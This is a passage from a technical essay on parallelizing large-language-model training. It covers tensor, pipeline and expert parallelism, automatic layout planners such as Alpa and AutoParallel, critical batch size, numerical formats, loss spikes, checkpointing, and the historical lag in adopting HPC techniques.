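GPU 45 is therefore at position 5 in stage 1 of copy 1. It shares its matrix operations with the other GPUs in its machine, which holds GPUs 40 to 47. It exchanges activations and their gradients with GPUs 37 and 53 in the neighbouring stages, and it adds up parameter gradients with GPU 13, its counterpart in the other copy. PyTorch calls such a grid a device mesh. MPI has had routines for arranging processes this way since its first version, and simulation codes use them regularly.

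Each GPU holds an eighth of each matrix in a quarter of the layers, or 302 million parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the parameters, gradients and optimizer state take 4.8 gigabytes, or 3.0 gigabytes if the two copies divide the optimizer state between them. With one-forward-one-backward scheduling and sequence parallelism, the first stage needs another 2.4 gigabytes for activations. The table shows the traffic for microbatches of one 4,096-token sequence.

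| Method | GPUs that communicate | Link | Sent per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | The 8 GPUs in a machine | NVLink | 2.8 GB per microbatch |
| Pipeline parallelism | Matching GPUs in neighbouring stages | InfiniBand | Up to 8.4 MB per microbatch |
| Data parallelism | Matching GPUs in the two copies | InfiniBand | 0.6 GB per step |

The pipeline figure is so low because, with sequence parallelism, each GPU holds only an eighth of its stage's output. Without it, each of the 8 GPUs holds the whole output, and a naive program sends it eight times. The data-parallel figure is for GPUs that sum gradients only after the last microbatch, as in the system Liang and colleagues describe. With 32 microbatches per copy, summing after each one would send 32 times as much data.

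A programmer who numbers the grid in the opposite order still gets correct results, but much more slowly. Each tensor-parallel group then has one GPU in every machine, so its traffic runs over the slow links between machines. At 50 gigabytes per second per GPU, communication for one microbatch takes 56 milliseconds in each stage instead of 9. Computation takes 19 milliseconds either way, so the stage takes 75 milliseconds in total instead of 28.

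Even with the right numbering, this may not be the best plan. An alternative without tensor parallelism runs 8 copies of the 8-stage pipeline from the previous section, with one stage on each machine. For a batch of 64 sequences, the step takes about 0.98 seconds with the original plan and 1.11 with the alternative, which has only 8 microbatches per copy and is idle almost half the time. For a batch of 1,024 sequences, the alternative is faster, taking 10.0 seconds compared with 14.4.

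There are 28 ways to divide 64 GPUs among three methods in powers of two, and each still requires choosing the schedule, microbatch size, sharding and recomputation. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* cites up to 10¹²⁵ configurations for a transformer with 80 layers. Testing configurations on real hardware is expensive. *AutoParallel* (Wang, Purandare and colleagues, 2026) cites a Hugging Face study that tried 3,306 configurations of Llama models on up to 512 GPUs. The tests cost about $469,000, and nearly half of the configurations ran out of memory.

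Combining methods also takes engineering work. The University of Washington's Piper paper found that none of three major frameworks fully supported using pipelines with stage 2 or stage 3 sharding. In one of them, TorchTitan, GPUs kept gathered parameters between some microbatches, so sharding saved much less memory than it should have.

### Expert parallelism

Mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router network picks the experts for each token, add another axis of parallelism. With expert parallelism, each GPU holds some of the experts, and each token is sent to the GPUs that hold its experts. This requires an all-to-all, a collective operation in which every process sends a different piece of data to every other process. A second all-to-all returns the results, and the backward pass needs two more. Parallel Fourier transforms use the same operation, and MPI has a version for pieces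 of unequal size.

Suppose the running example had experts as large as its feed-forward blocks, spread over the 8 GPUs of a machine, with two experts per token. Each GPU starts with 512 tokens of a sequence. If the router spreads them evenly, each GPU sends 7.3 megabytes in each all-to-all, or 29 megabytes per layer over the forward and backward passes. With tensor parallelism, each GPU would send 117 megabytes for an ordinary feed-forward block over the same two passes. But large models often have too many experts for one machine, so much of their expert traffic goes over the slower links between machines.

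Routers rarely spread tokens evenly. GPUs with less work must wait for those holding popular experts, and which experts are popular can change from step to step, so no fixed layout removes the problem. The all-to-all may also compete with the data-parallel all-reduce for the same links. The Washington team describes three remedies: running both at once, running one after the other, or cutting the all-reduce into smaller pieces. Each can add delays elsewhere, and the team considers the overall effect hard to predict. In one test, a schedule that overlaps expert traffic with computation raised throughput by 13% in Piper but by only 3% in TorchTitan. The team attributes the smaller gain to TorchTitan threads that unintentionally wait for each other.

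### Choosing a layout by adding up costs

For a matrix product Cᵢⱼ = Σₖ AᵢₖBₖⱼ, a parallel programmer can divide the loop over i, j or k among the GPUs. If A holds activations and B holds parameters, dividing i splits the tokens, as data parallelism does. Dividing j splits the parameters by columns. Dividing k splits them by rows and produces partial sums, which the GPUs must then add together. Whenever one operation's output isn't laid out the way the next operation needs it, the GPUs have to communicate.

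The table applies this to the forward pass of the feed-forward block Z = f(XW₁)W₂ in the running example, with one sequence and 8 GPUs. Every GPU starts with all of X and must end with all of Z.

| W₁ split by | W₂ split by | Communication | Sent per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns | Rows | All-reduce of Z | 59 MB |
| Columns | Columns | All-gather of the widened array, then of Z | 147 MB |
| Rows | Rows | Reduce-scatter of the widened array, all-reduce of Z | 176 MB |
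| Rows | Columns | All-reduce of the widened array, all-gather of Z | 264 MB |

Megatron-LM's combination has the lowest overhead, and a program can find it immediately by totaling the overhead of each of the four combinations. A whole network has too many combinations to try them all, so automatic planners need better search methods.

### FlexFlow, GSPMD and Alpa

*Beyond Data and Model Parallelism for Deep Neural Networks* (Jia, Zaharia and Aiken, 2018) presented a planner called FlexFlow. For every operation, a plan specifies which dimensions of the output to cut, into how many pieces, and which GPU computes each piece. FlexFlow searches for a plan using a method that numerical analysts know as the Metropolis algorithm. It starts from plain data parallelism or a random plan, then repeatedly picks a random operation, gives it a random new layout and predicts the new plan's running time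 with a simulator. It always accepts a faster plan and accepts a slower one with probability exp(−βΔ), where Δ is the extra time and β is a constant. Accepting some slower plans lets the search leave plans that no single change can improve.

FlexFlow's plans were 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as data parallelism and expert-designed plans on five of six networks. On the sixth, an image network, the search produced a plan close to data parallelism. In two small cases with about 10¹¹ possible plans each, an exhaustive search confirmed that FlexFlow had found the best one. Researchers disagree about whether FlexFlow's search space includes pipelines. *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024), a literature review, counts parallelism between layers as part of the space but notes the disagreement.

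*GSPMD* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) described a Google compiler that leaves the choice of layout to people. The user writes a program as if for one device and marks how to divide a few of its arrays. The compiler passes these marks from operation to operation until every array has a layout, then inserts the necessary communication. Seven marks per transformer layer, about 0.7% of the arrays, were enough. An expert layer is a matrix product with one more index, so users can divide it in the same way. The system reached 50–62% utilization on up to 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips, with models of up to a trillion parameters.

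The GSPMD paper describes three layouts for a transformer. The first cut the matrices too finely for efficient computation and left too many activations on each device. The second fixed the matrix problem, and the third also divided the activations fully. GSPMD saved people from rewriting the program for each layout, but they still had to work out the layouts themselves.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Alpa*, automated the choice by splitting it into two levels, much as the cluster has two levels of links. Within a stage, integer programming picks a layout for every operation so that the total cost of communication is as small as possible. Dynamic programming then divides the network into stages and the cluster into groups of GPUs. If stage i takes time tᵢ on its group and there are m microbatches, the quantity to minimise is

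Σᵢ tᵢ + (m − 1) · maxᵢ tᵢ

For p equal stages this is (m + p − 1)t, the length of a training step in the GPipe and 1F1B schedules.

Zheng and colleagues tested Alpa on 8 machines of 8 GPUs, as in the running example, but with much slower links between machines. On GPT models with up to 39 billion parameters, Alpa matched Megatron-LM and was slightly better in several settings. Its plans closely resembled the best hand-made ones. They divided the model into equal stages and, within each stage, split the batch where memory allowed and other dimensions where it didn't. With a batch of 1,024 sequences, the best Megatron-LM plans mostly did not use tensor parallelism, which agrees with the calculation for the running example.

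For mixture-of-experts models, Alpa found a layout similar to expert parallelism and combined it with pipelines. With this plan, training was 3.5 times as fast as with DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training framework, on two machines and 9.7 times as fast on four. DeepSpeed's implementation had no pipelines for these models, so the difference reflects the slow network more than the quality of human planning. Alpa also planned the training of a large image network for which nobody had designed a layout by hand, and reached 80% of ideal scaling on four machines.

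Planning for the 39-billion-parameter model took about 40 minutes, nearly all of it spent compiling and timing candidate stages. The dynamic programming took 1.65 seconds, so a system that reasons faster would have saved almost no time there.

### Current planners

AutoParallel, a Meta planner from October 2026, starts from a grid of GPUs and a program for a single GPU. The parallel programmer in the porting version starts from nearly the same place. Along each axis of the grid, an array can be copied, split along one of its dimensions, or held as partial sums. The planner chooses a layout for every operation in the forward and backward passes to minimize the estimated time for computation and communication.

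For Llama 3 8B, the exact form of this problem has 12,900 decision variables on a one-dimensional grid and 523 million on a four-dimensional one. To keep the search manageable, the planner first solves each axis separately, then considers only plans that differ from that solution in at most two axes per operation. The planner matched the exact solver in all three cases that solver could finish, and planning took between 25 seconds and 4 minutes.

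Wang and colleagues compared AutoParallel's plans with expert-written ones for TorchTitan on 8 to 128 GPUs. AutoParallel was faster in 9 of 14 configurations, by up to 18.3%, and at most 3.6% slower in the others. Some of the difference may come from how the two systems compile and overlap operations, which the comparison doesn't isolate.

On MuseGlimmer, a Meta model with 30 billion parameters, AutoParallel found the same plan as the experts, including the column-then-row split and sequence parallelism. On Llama 3 8B, its plan differs from the experts' after attention, where it regroups the results from heads to tokens with an all-to-all and multiplies them by the complete output matrix, which it gathers first. With 8 GPUs in a tensor-parallel group, the all-to-all moves an eighth as much data as the reduce-scatter it replaces. Engineers already knew both techniques, but the expert plan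 didn't combine them in one operation.

A simple model based on latency and bandwidth ranked the collective operations by speed incorrectly, because NCCL changes its algorithm depending on message size and network layout. Wang and colleagues therefore copied NCCL's selection rules into the planner and corrected its time estimates with benchmarks from the target cluster.

Piper, by contrast, leaves the plan to the user and automates only the details of carrying it out. *Piper* (2026) presents this as a way to support many schedules without building particular combinations into the software. In *Agents need abstractions too*, a talk on the project, Wang and Kasikci list automated search by AI agents as a next step and say that Piper's interface "restricts the search space" for them.

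### What people put into the search space

The results on MuseGlimmer and GPT suggest that the step is short. AutoParallel arrived at splitting one matrix by columns and the next by rows, and Alpa arrived at equal stages, by minimising a total cost rather than by following a built-in rule. Alpa's developers listed the ways to divide each basic operation by hand, which was feasible because there are fewer than 80 operations. For a matrix product, the list consists of splitting each of the three loops or a combination of them, which any parallel programmer could write down. Integer and dynamic programming are also standard methods, so the parallel programmer could build its own planner.

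But people who already knew which layouts work built many of them into the planners. Alpa divides the optimizer state because its developers added a rule that, after the search, replaces an all-reduce with a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. AutoParallel's rules require the parameters to be divided among the GPUs, and its data-parallel axes always split the batch, so it didn't discover sharded data parallelism. It doesn't search over pipelines, and users write the routing for mixture-of-experts layers themselves. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* describes early planners as combining existing forms of parallelism. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a planner for a 438-billion-parameter model on 4,096 devices whose search space includes candidates made by human experts.

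The choice of search space can matter more than the search method. *Tangram* (2026), a paper on planning for clusters with mixed GPUs, notes that the techniques a planner supports determine which types of plans it can produce. FlexFlow's plans were 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as those from an earlier system that used reinforcement learning but could only assign whole operations to GPUs. Jia and colleagues attribute the gain to FlexFlow's larger search space.

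A planner can also miss techniques outside its search space. Zheng and colleagues designed Alpa to add together the forward and backward times of each stage and use a fixed type of schedule, so it could not have found a plan that splits the backward pass, as zero-bubble pipelines do.

The search results are therefore good evidence about dividing matrix operations, where the search space consists of loops that the parallel programmer already knows how to divide. They are much weaker evidence about microbatches, sharded optimizer state or the split backward pass, because people either supplied those ideas or left them out. A fairer test, which none of these projects ran, would have someone who has never seen a training framework define the search space. Every planner also needs a network as its input, so the results apply only to the porting version of the question.

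## What has to be learned by running training

A layout can be correct and fast without producing a good network. *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, a blog post by a supercomputing engineer, reports that researchers using Frontier, an American supercomputer, fed data through a trillion-parameter model only to measure throughput, on up to 3,072 GPUs. News reports claimed that they had trained the model. By the post's rough estimate, a full run on that many GPUs would take between 107 days and 9.8 years.

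Many things can go wrong in that time that a comparison with the serial program would not reveal. Engineers handle them with know-how, facts about training that people normally learn by running it. The parallel programmer would not have to rediscover all of it in full-size runs, which would take far longer than days, because some of it follows from theory and small experiments can supply more.

| Topic | Deducible | Measurable in small experiments | Visible only at large scale |
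|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Larger batches bring diminishing returns | Where the returns diminish for a given dataset and update rule | Whether the trend holds for the longest runs |
| Number formats | Which sums need 32 bits, and loss scaling | Whether 8-bit products harm a short run | Whether they harm a long one |
| Instability | Too large a step makes the loss rise | The largest safe step, and how to approach it | Spikes that appear only with very large batches or late in training |
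| Failures | The best interval between saves | The time to save and restart | The failure rate, slow GPUs and faulty ones |
| Speed | Upper limits from operation and byte counts | The actual speed on a few machines | Delays on a crowded network |

### The critical batch size

To keep more data-parallel GPUs busy, engineers usually enlarge the batch. This shortens training only if the run then needs fewer steps.

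McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, used elementary theory to work out when it does. Let G be the true gradient, Σ the covariance of the gradients of single examples, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The gradient from a batch of B examples has covariance Σ/B, and a step of size ε along it changes the loss on average by

−ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

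With the best choice of ε, the loss falls by

ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

Well below the noise scale B_noise, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. Well above it, doubling the batch achieves almost nothing. Over a whole run, this leads to

steps = S_min(1 + B_crit/B) and examples = E_min(1 + B/B_crit)

where S_min and E_min are the smallest possible numbers of steps and examples, and B_crit is the critical batch size. A run at the critical batch size needs twice both minimums. Going from a quarter of this size to four times this size takes 16 times as many GPUs, but reduces the steps only from 5 to 1.25 times the minimum. The run is four times as fast and uses four times as much computation.

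A numerical analyst could derive all of this but would have to measure the numbers. On eight tasks, McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. They also remark that people had trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection, for years with much smaller batches than necessary. Large batches often need careful tuning, so someone who tries one without tuning may wrongly conclude that large batches don't work.

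The theory assumes plain gradient steps, and the usual measure, the noise scale tr(Σ)/|G|², also assumes that the loss curves equally in all directions. Neither assumption holds for language models trained with Adam, so Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took saved states of two language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, continued training from each for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch size whose loss was at most 0.01 above that of the others. The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the noise scale as a useful intuition,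 not an exact estimate.

Merrill and colleagues used only one machine to make these measurements for the smaller model and eight for the larger. They then trained the smaller model with a batch that started at 1,024 sequences and doubled twice, which took 43% fewer steps than using 1,024 throughout and slightly improved the loss. Using 4,096 sequences throughout took 75% fewer steps, and after a final training stage the loss was only 0.002 worse than with 1,024 throughout, well within the tolerance of 0.01, although the model did somewhat worse on question-answering tasks. Misjudging the critical size early in a run may therefore do little harm.

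Other recent work also found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found this with models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical size as the batch at which a run needs 20% more steps than perfect scaling would require. For D training tokens, their fit gives a critical size of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found nearly the same exponent with a different setup.

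At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the running example would train on 193 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues' formula then gives a critical batch size of about 4.6 million tokens, or 1,130 sequences. A cluster of 64 GPUs is far below this limit, but several thousand GPUs would exceed it even at one sequence per GPU. The limit also affects the choice of layout, because the plan without tensor parallelism is worthwhile only with large batches, such as 1,024 sequences, which is just under the limit.

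*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a published formula as a quick substitute for the experiments. It takes its batch sizes from Zhang and colleagues' fit, reduces them by 20% for safety, and rounds down to a power of two. For the running example, this gives 512 sequences.

Published formulas for the batch size that gives the lowest loss don't always agree. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) lists several, with exponents from 0.38 to 0.69. For a trillion tokens, two of them give batch sizes of 4.1 million and 15.5 million tokens. One set of training runs behind these formulas took nearly a million GPU-hours, which would occupy 64 GPUs for almost two years. Schaipp recovered nearly the same result from 28% of the runs by fitting a formula that also uses runs with poor batch sizes. Better statistics can save much of the experimental work,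 but far from all of it.

Some of the variation in critical batch size is real. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), it was about 570 when judged by the loss and about a third of that when judged by how well the model ranked its top results. The update rule also matters. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that AdamW got worse with very large batches, while two newer rules, Muon and SOAP, still worked well with batches of 100 million tokens.

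This finding also affects the parallel program. Muon and SOAP need whole matrices, so Khona and colleagues gave each GPU complete layers to update. Adam's optimizer state can be split anywhere, and a parallel programmer who had sharded it that way would have to revise the scheme for Muon or SOAP.

### Adjusting the step size

A larger batch normally needs a larger step size, or learning rate. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) multiplied both by the same factor. If the gradient hardly changes over k small steps, one step k times as long ends up in almost the same place. With this rule, they increased the batch for an image network from 256 to 8,192 and the number of GPUs from 8 to 256, and cut the training time from 29 hours to one hour without loss of accuracy. Accuracy dropped rapidly at batch sizes somewhat above 8,192.

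An equally sensible derivation gives a square-root rule instead. The random part of an update has covariance η²Σ/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size, so keeping it constant requires η to grow with the square root of B. Khona and colleagues use this rule. For a batch four times as large, the linear rule quadruples the learning rate and the square-root rule doubles it. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a sweep with a fitted exponent of 0.558, which gives a factor of 2.2. In the same sweep, the best loss varied by no more than 0.004 across batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens.

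Bergsma and colleagues recommend a third rule for AdamW: leave the learning rate alone and adjust the weight decay, a slight shrinking of the parameters at every step. In their tests, this did better than tuning the learning rate at six of eight batch sizes. All three rules are defensible in theory, but a few short runs are enough to choose among them.

Goyal and colleagues also list mistakes that let a network train but make it less accurate. One common form of the update stores past gradients already multiplied by the learning rate. Programmers who use it may forget to rescale these stored values when the rate changes, which can make training unstable. Another mistake is having each GPU shuffle the training examples independently instead of dividing a single shuffled list among all the GPUs. Comparing gradients on one batch would not reveal either mistake, though each takes only a line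 or two to fix once it is known.

### Number formats

A numerical analyst would foresee most of the problems with training in 16 bits. FP16, the older 16-bit format, has a smallest positive value of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes zero. Loss scaling addresses this. The program multiplies the loss by, say, 1,024 before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same factor, then divides the gradients by 1,024 in 32 bits before the update.

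If the loss-scaling factor is too large, some gradients overflow. Programs usually skip the update and halve the factor, then raise it again after many steps without an overflow. When training runs on many GPUs, all of them have to skip the same update. In plain data parallelism this happens automatically, because an infinite value stays infinite in the all-reduce and reaches every copy. With sharded gradients, the infinite value appears only on the GPU that holds the affected piece, so the GPUs have to tell each other whether an overflow occurred. The parallel programmer could work this out, but might do so only after a training run has failed.

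BF16, the newer format, covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers, so it doesn't need loss scaling, but it has only 8 significant bits. Adding up 4,096 ones in BF16 gives 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. In FP16, the sum stops at 2,048. Matrix products in the running example add up at least 4,096 terms per entry, so the hardware has to accumulate them in a wider format even when the inputs have 16 bits. The sums inside normalisation layers, the attention weights and the gradient sums across GPUs should also use a wider format.

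Adam's running averages need 32 bits for the same reason the parameters do. The average of the squared gradient is commonly set to shrink by 0.1% per step, but BF16 rounds each reduction away, so the average never decays.

Theory is less useful for 8-bit formats. One common format has a largest value of 448 and only 4 significant bits, so neighbouring numbers differ by up to 12%. An analyst would conclude that every array, or every block of an array, needs its own scaling factor. But a single huge entry then pushes the rest of its block towards zero, and the only way to find out how often such entries occur is to examine a trained network. The rounding errors also act as noise, which training tolerates to some extent. Short runs can rule out a bad scheme, but a scheme that works in short runs may still fail over trillions of tokens.

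### Loss spikes

The loss sometimes jumps during a run, and it may come back down within a few hundred steps or stay high for good. The simplest cause is a step that is too long. In theory, any step more than twice as long as the best one can make the loss rise. But the safe length depends on the curvature of the loss, which changes during training. Bergsma and colleagues had to find by trial the maximum learning rate above which the loss spiked and the runs did not recover.

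Training is especially delicate at the start because the network changes quickly. Goyal and colleagues first tried a low learning rate for five passes through the data, then switched to the full rate. With large batches, the error could spike at the switch. Raising the rate gradually over the same five passes prevented the spike, and the exact length of this warmup made little difference. A programmer who saw the spike would probably think of this fix without help.

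Other spikes appear only under conditions that small tests rarely include. SOAP rotates each gradient into a coordinate system that it estimates from earlier gradients. Khona and colleagues found that the loss spiked with large batches, though not with small ones, because this estimate lagged behind the current gradients. Updating the coordinate system at every step and estimating it more accurately removed the spikes.

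However, a large batch doesn't necessarily require a large cluster. A few GPUs can process it in pieces and add up the gradients before the update, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments. The parallel programmer could therefore study large-batch instability on 64 GPUs, but using fewer GPUs wouldn't reduce the computation. A step with 100 million tokens per batch takes 100 times as much computation as a step with one million.

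When the loss spikes, engineers usually cap the norm of the gradient, lower the learning rate, or return to a saved state and skip the batches just before the spike. Finding the cause is harder, since corrupted data, an overflow or a faulty chip can produce the same loss curve. Repeating the steps from a saved state on different GPUs, with the same data and random numbers, helps to separate these explanations. If the spike disappears, the hardware is the likely cause.

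### Failures and checkpoints

One failed GPU normally stops the whole run, because the others wait for its data. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. The run can resume after a failure only if the program regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the training state on disk.

Supercomputing centres have had a formula for the best interval between checkpoints since the 1970s. Suppose that saving takes time C, failures occur on average every M, and the program saves after every interval W. Saving costs a fraction C/W of the time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which costs another W/2M. The sum is smallest for

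W = √(2CM)

which is called the Young-Daly rule. The table applies it to a 60-second save. It assumes that failures are proportional to the number of GPUs.

| GPUs | Average time between failures | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 33 days | 5.1 hours | 0.6% |
| 1,024 | 49 hours | 77 minutes | 2.6% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes | 10% |

On the largest cluster, restarts of ten minutes each would take up another 5% of the time. Cutting the save to 10 seconds would lower the 10% loss to about 4%, so it is worth copying the state to ordinary memory first and writing it to disk while training continues.

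The parallel programmer already knows the rule and can work out what to save. In the running example, this is the 116 gigabytes of optimizer state (which includes the 32-bit parameters), the position in the training data and the state of the random number generators. But the programmer doesn't know M, and on 64 GPUs it might wait a month for the first failure. Code for detecting failures and restarting would hardly be used in that time. A careful engineer would test this code by killing processes on purpose, but real hardware also fails in ways that are harder to imitate.

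If one GPU in a training run is 10% below speed, the others wait for it, and the whole run slows down by nearly as much. If one GPU in a thousand has this problem, a cluster of 64 has a 6% chance of containing one, while a cluster of 16,000 probably has around 16. The time per step doesn't show which GPU is slow, because they all finish together. The programmer has to measure how long each one computes and how long it waits. The slow GPU hardly waits, as MPI programmers know from looking for uneven workloads.

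Silent data corruption, in which a defective chip occasionally returns a wrong number without reporting an error, is harder to catch. In data parallelism, if this happens after the all-reduce, the copies of the model differ, and comparing checksums exposes the error. If it happens before, the all-reduce spreads the error to every copy, so the copies still match. Running every computation twice on different chips would find the fault, but it would double the computing required. Engineers therefore test suspicious chips separately or repeat only some of the steps.

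### From a working program to a fast one

Engineers measure a run's efficiency by its model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the hardware's peak arithmetic rate that goes into the model's own computation, excluding recomputed activations. Both plans for the running example compute the right gradients, but their MFU differs. Assuming a round figure of 1,000 trillion operations per second for the peak, the combined plan reaches 24% with a batch of 64 sequences, and the plan without tensor parallelism reaches 38% with a batch of 1,024.

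These figures assume that the GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second whenever it computes. Reaching that rate requires writing or choosing good matrix routines, merging small operations so that data moves to and from memory less often, and keeping the GPU from waiting for the CPU. CUDA experts do this work professionally and can do most of it on one machine. Slow links between machines also reduce throughput. On Frontier, according to the blog post, throughput per GPU halved as soon as a tensor-parallel group extended beyond the fast links. A program with an MFU of 10% would still train the same network, but take four times as long as one with 40%.

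### Know-how in print

For a long time, people acquired much of this knowledge by working at a company that trained large models. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* (Tazi, Mom and colleagues, 2025), a free guide from the AI company Hugging Face, says it had been "well kept within a handful big industry labs". According to The Decoder's news article *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*, the guide draws on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 GPUs and took over six months to develop. An AI system could read its text of about 30,000 words in seconds.

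A later Hugging Face guide, the *Smol Training Playbook* (2025), also covers what went wrong in training. The team restarted the training of a 3-billion-parameter model after a trillion tokens because GPUs in the same tensor-parallel group had used identical random seeds. They had noticed that the model scored worse than its smaller predecessor, and a team without a predecessor to compare it with might have finished the run without finding the bug.

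A good deal of training know-how is no longer tacit, in the sense of knowledge that people can pass on only by working together. A reader can copy a learning rate, a warmup schedule or a batch-size formula from a guide without repeating the experiments. Diagnosis is harder to write down, because a reader who looks up the possible causes of a loss spike still has to work out which one applies to the run at hand. Settings can also go out of date, because some of them, such as the critical batch size, depend on the update rule. The parallel programmer has none of these guides and would have to run the experiments itself.

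*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems benefit from written know-how. AI agents were given written procedures for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records, then had 10 hours on one GPU to improve small language models. The average score of an agent based on GPT-5.4 rose from 23.2 to 26.9, and that of one based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 12.1 to 19.6. The developers' own tuned versions of the same small models scored 51.1. The procedures came with ready-made scripts, which may account for some of the gain. Because the agents used a single GPU, they did not have to deal with slow or failed machines in a cluster, or with a batch of 100 million tokens.

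## How long human engineers took

Parallel programmers had published most of the techniques used in a training stack years before anyone trained a large neural network. The time deep learning researchers then took to use them is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how large the inferential step is, though it is poorly controlled.

### Dating the delay

Patarasuk and Yuan (2007) presented a version of ring all-reduce at a conference in March 2007, in *Bandwidth Efficient All-reduce Operation on Tree Topologies*. *Deep Speech 2* (2015), a paper on a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu, describes a ring all-reduce that the team had written for its own training runs. The dates usually given for ring all-reduce, 2009 and 2017, are too late. They refer to Patarasuk and Yuan's journal article and to a Baidu blog post about using the ring for neural networks.

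Sharded data parallelism relies on splitting an all-reduce into a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. Rabenseifner (2004) optimised this split but credited the idea to earlier work, so the idea dates from 2004 at the latest.

It is harder to say when deep learning first needed each technique. A reasonable date for summing gradients efficiently is December 2012, when Google researchers presented DistBelief, a system that trained networks on many machines at once. The need to divide a model that is too big for one GPU perhaps dates from February 2016. Baidu Research's 2017 post *Bringing HPC Techniques to Deep Learning* (HPC is high-performance computing) cites a language model from that month with over a billion parameters, which took 32 GPUs three weeks to train. With Adam and 32-bit numbers, the training state of such a model takes up at least 16 gigabytes, more than the 12 gigabytes on the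 GPUs that Baidu had used for its speech recogniser.

| Ingredient known in parallel computing | First needed in deep learning | Published for deep learning | Lag after the need (after the ingredient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring all-reduce, 2007 | December 2012 | December 2015, by Baidu | 3 years (9 years) |
| Pipelined particle sweeps, 1992 | February 2016 | June 2018, PipeDream, and November 2018, GPipe | 2.3 years (26 years) |
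| Block matrix multiplication with SUMMA, 1997 | February 2016 | September 2019, Megatron-LM | 3.6 years (22 years) |
| All-reduce split into two halves, 2004 or earlier | February 2016 | October 2019, ZeRO | 3.7 years (15 years) |

The lag between an ingredient and its deep learning version is a poor measure of how difficult the step was. The ingredients appeared over 15 years, but their deep learning versions appeared within four years of each other, and the newest ingredient was the first to be used in deep learning. The lags mostly reflect how long the field managed without large models.

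The time from when a technique was needed to when it was published is more informative, but it depends heavily on the starting date. One possible start is February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. Its training state takes up 24 gigabytes, most of the memory of the 32-gigabyte GPUs on which Rajbhandari and colleagues tested ZeRO. Counting from then, Megatron-LM took 7 months and ZeRO took 8, while both pipeline papers had already come out.

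The count could also start much earlier, with *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013). Coates, Huval and colleagues connected GPU servers with InfiniBand and MPI, trained networks with a billion parameters on 3 machines in a couple of days, and scaled to 11 billion parameters on 16 machines. At four bytes each, 11 billion parameters take up 44 gigabytes, far more than any GPU of the time could hold, so the team must have split the network across GPUs. Counting from 2013, Megatron-LM took six years, but a team that knew MPI had already found some way to split a network as soon as it wanted one that large.

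### Several teams at once

If the step is short, several teams should develop solutions at about the same time once the need is clear, and to some extent they did. PipeDream (Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford) and GPipe (Google) appeared within five months of each other. Megatron-LM and ZeRO, which solve the same memory problem in different ways, appeared within a month of each other.

Several companies also made progress on data parallelism in 2017. Baidu released its ring all-reduce as a library, Goyal and colleagues at Facebook described training on 256 GPUs, and IBM announced a library that scaled several existing frameworks to 256 GPUs. According to insideHPC's *IBM Scales TensorFlow and Caffe to 256 GPUs* (2017), IBM had previously taken 16 days to train one image network on a single server with four GPUs.

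Uber released its Horovod library in the same year, but it wasn't an independent invention. Del Balso and Sergeev (2017) write in *Meet Horovod* that Facebook's result had made them more eager to distribute their training and that they built on Baidu's draft code. Their article appeared less than ten months after Baidu's post. That interval is good evidence of how quickly engineers adopt a method they have read about, but much weaker evidence of how quickly they would have thought of it.

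Uber's engineers had already adopted the ring when timelines of their runs showed that models with many small arrays performed many tiny all-reduces. An MPI programmer could have predicted this problem, but Uber found it by profiling. Merging the all-reduces, as PyTorch does with its buckets, raised performance by up to 65% on an ordinary network.

### The years of parameter servers

The argument that the step is large rests on what engineers used before all-reduce. DistBelief used parameter servers, machines that hold the parameters while other machines, called workers, compute gradients. Each worker sends its gradients to the servers, fetches the latest parameters and continues without waiting for the other workers, so some gradients are out of date when they arrive, as in the original PipeDream.

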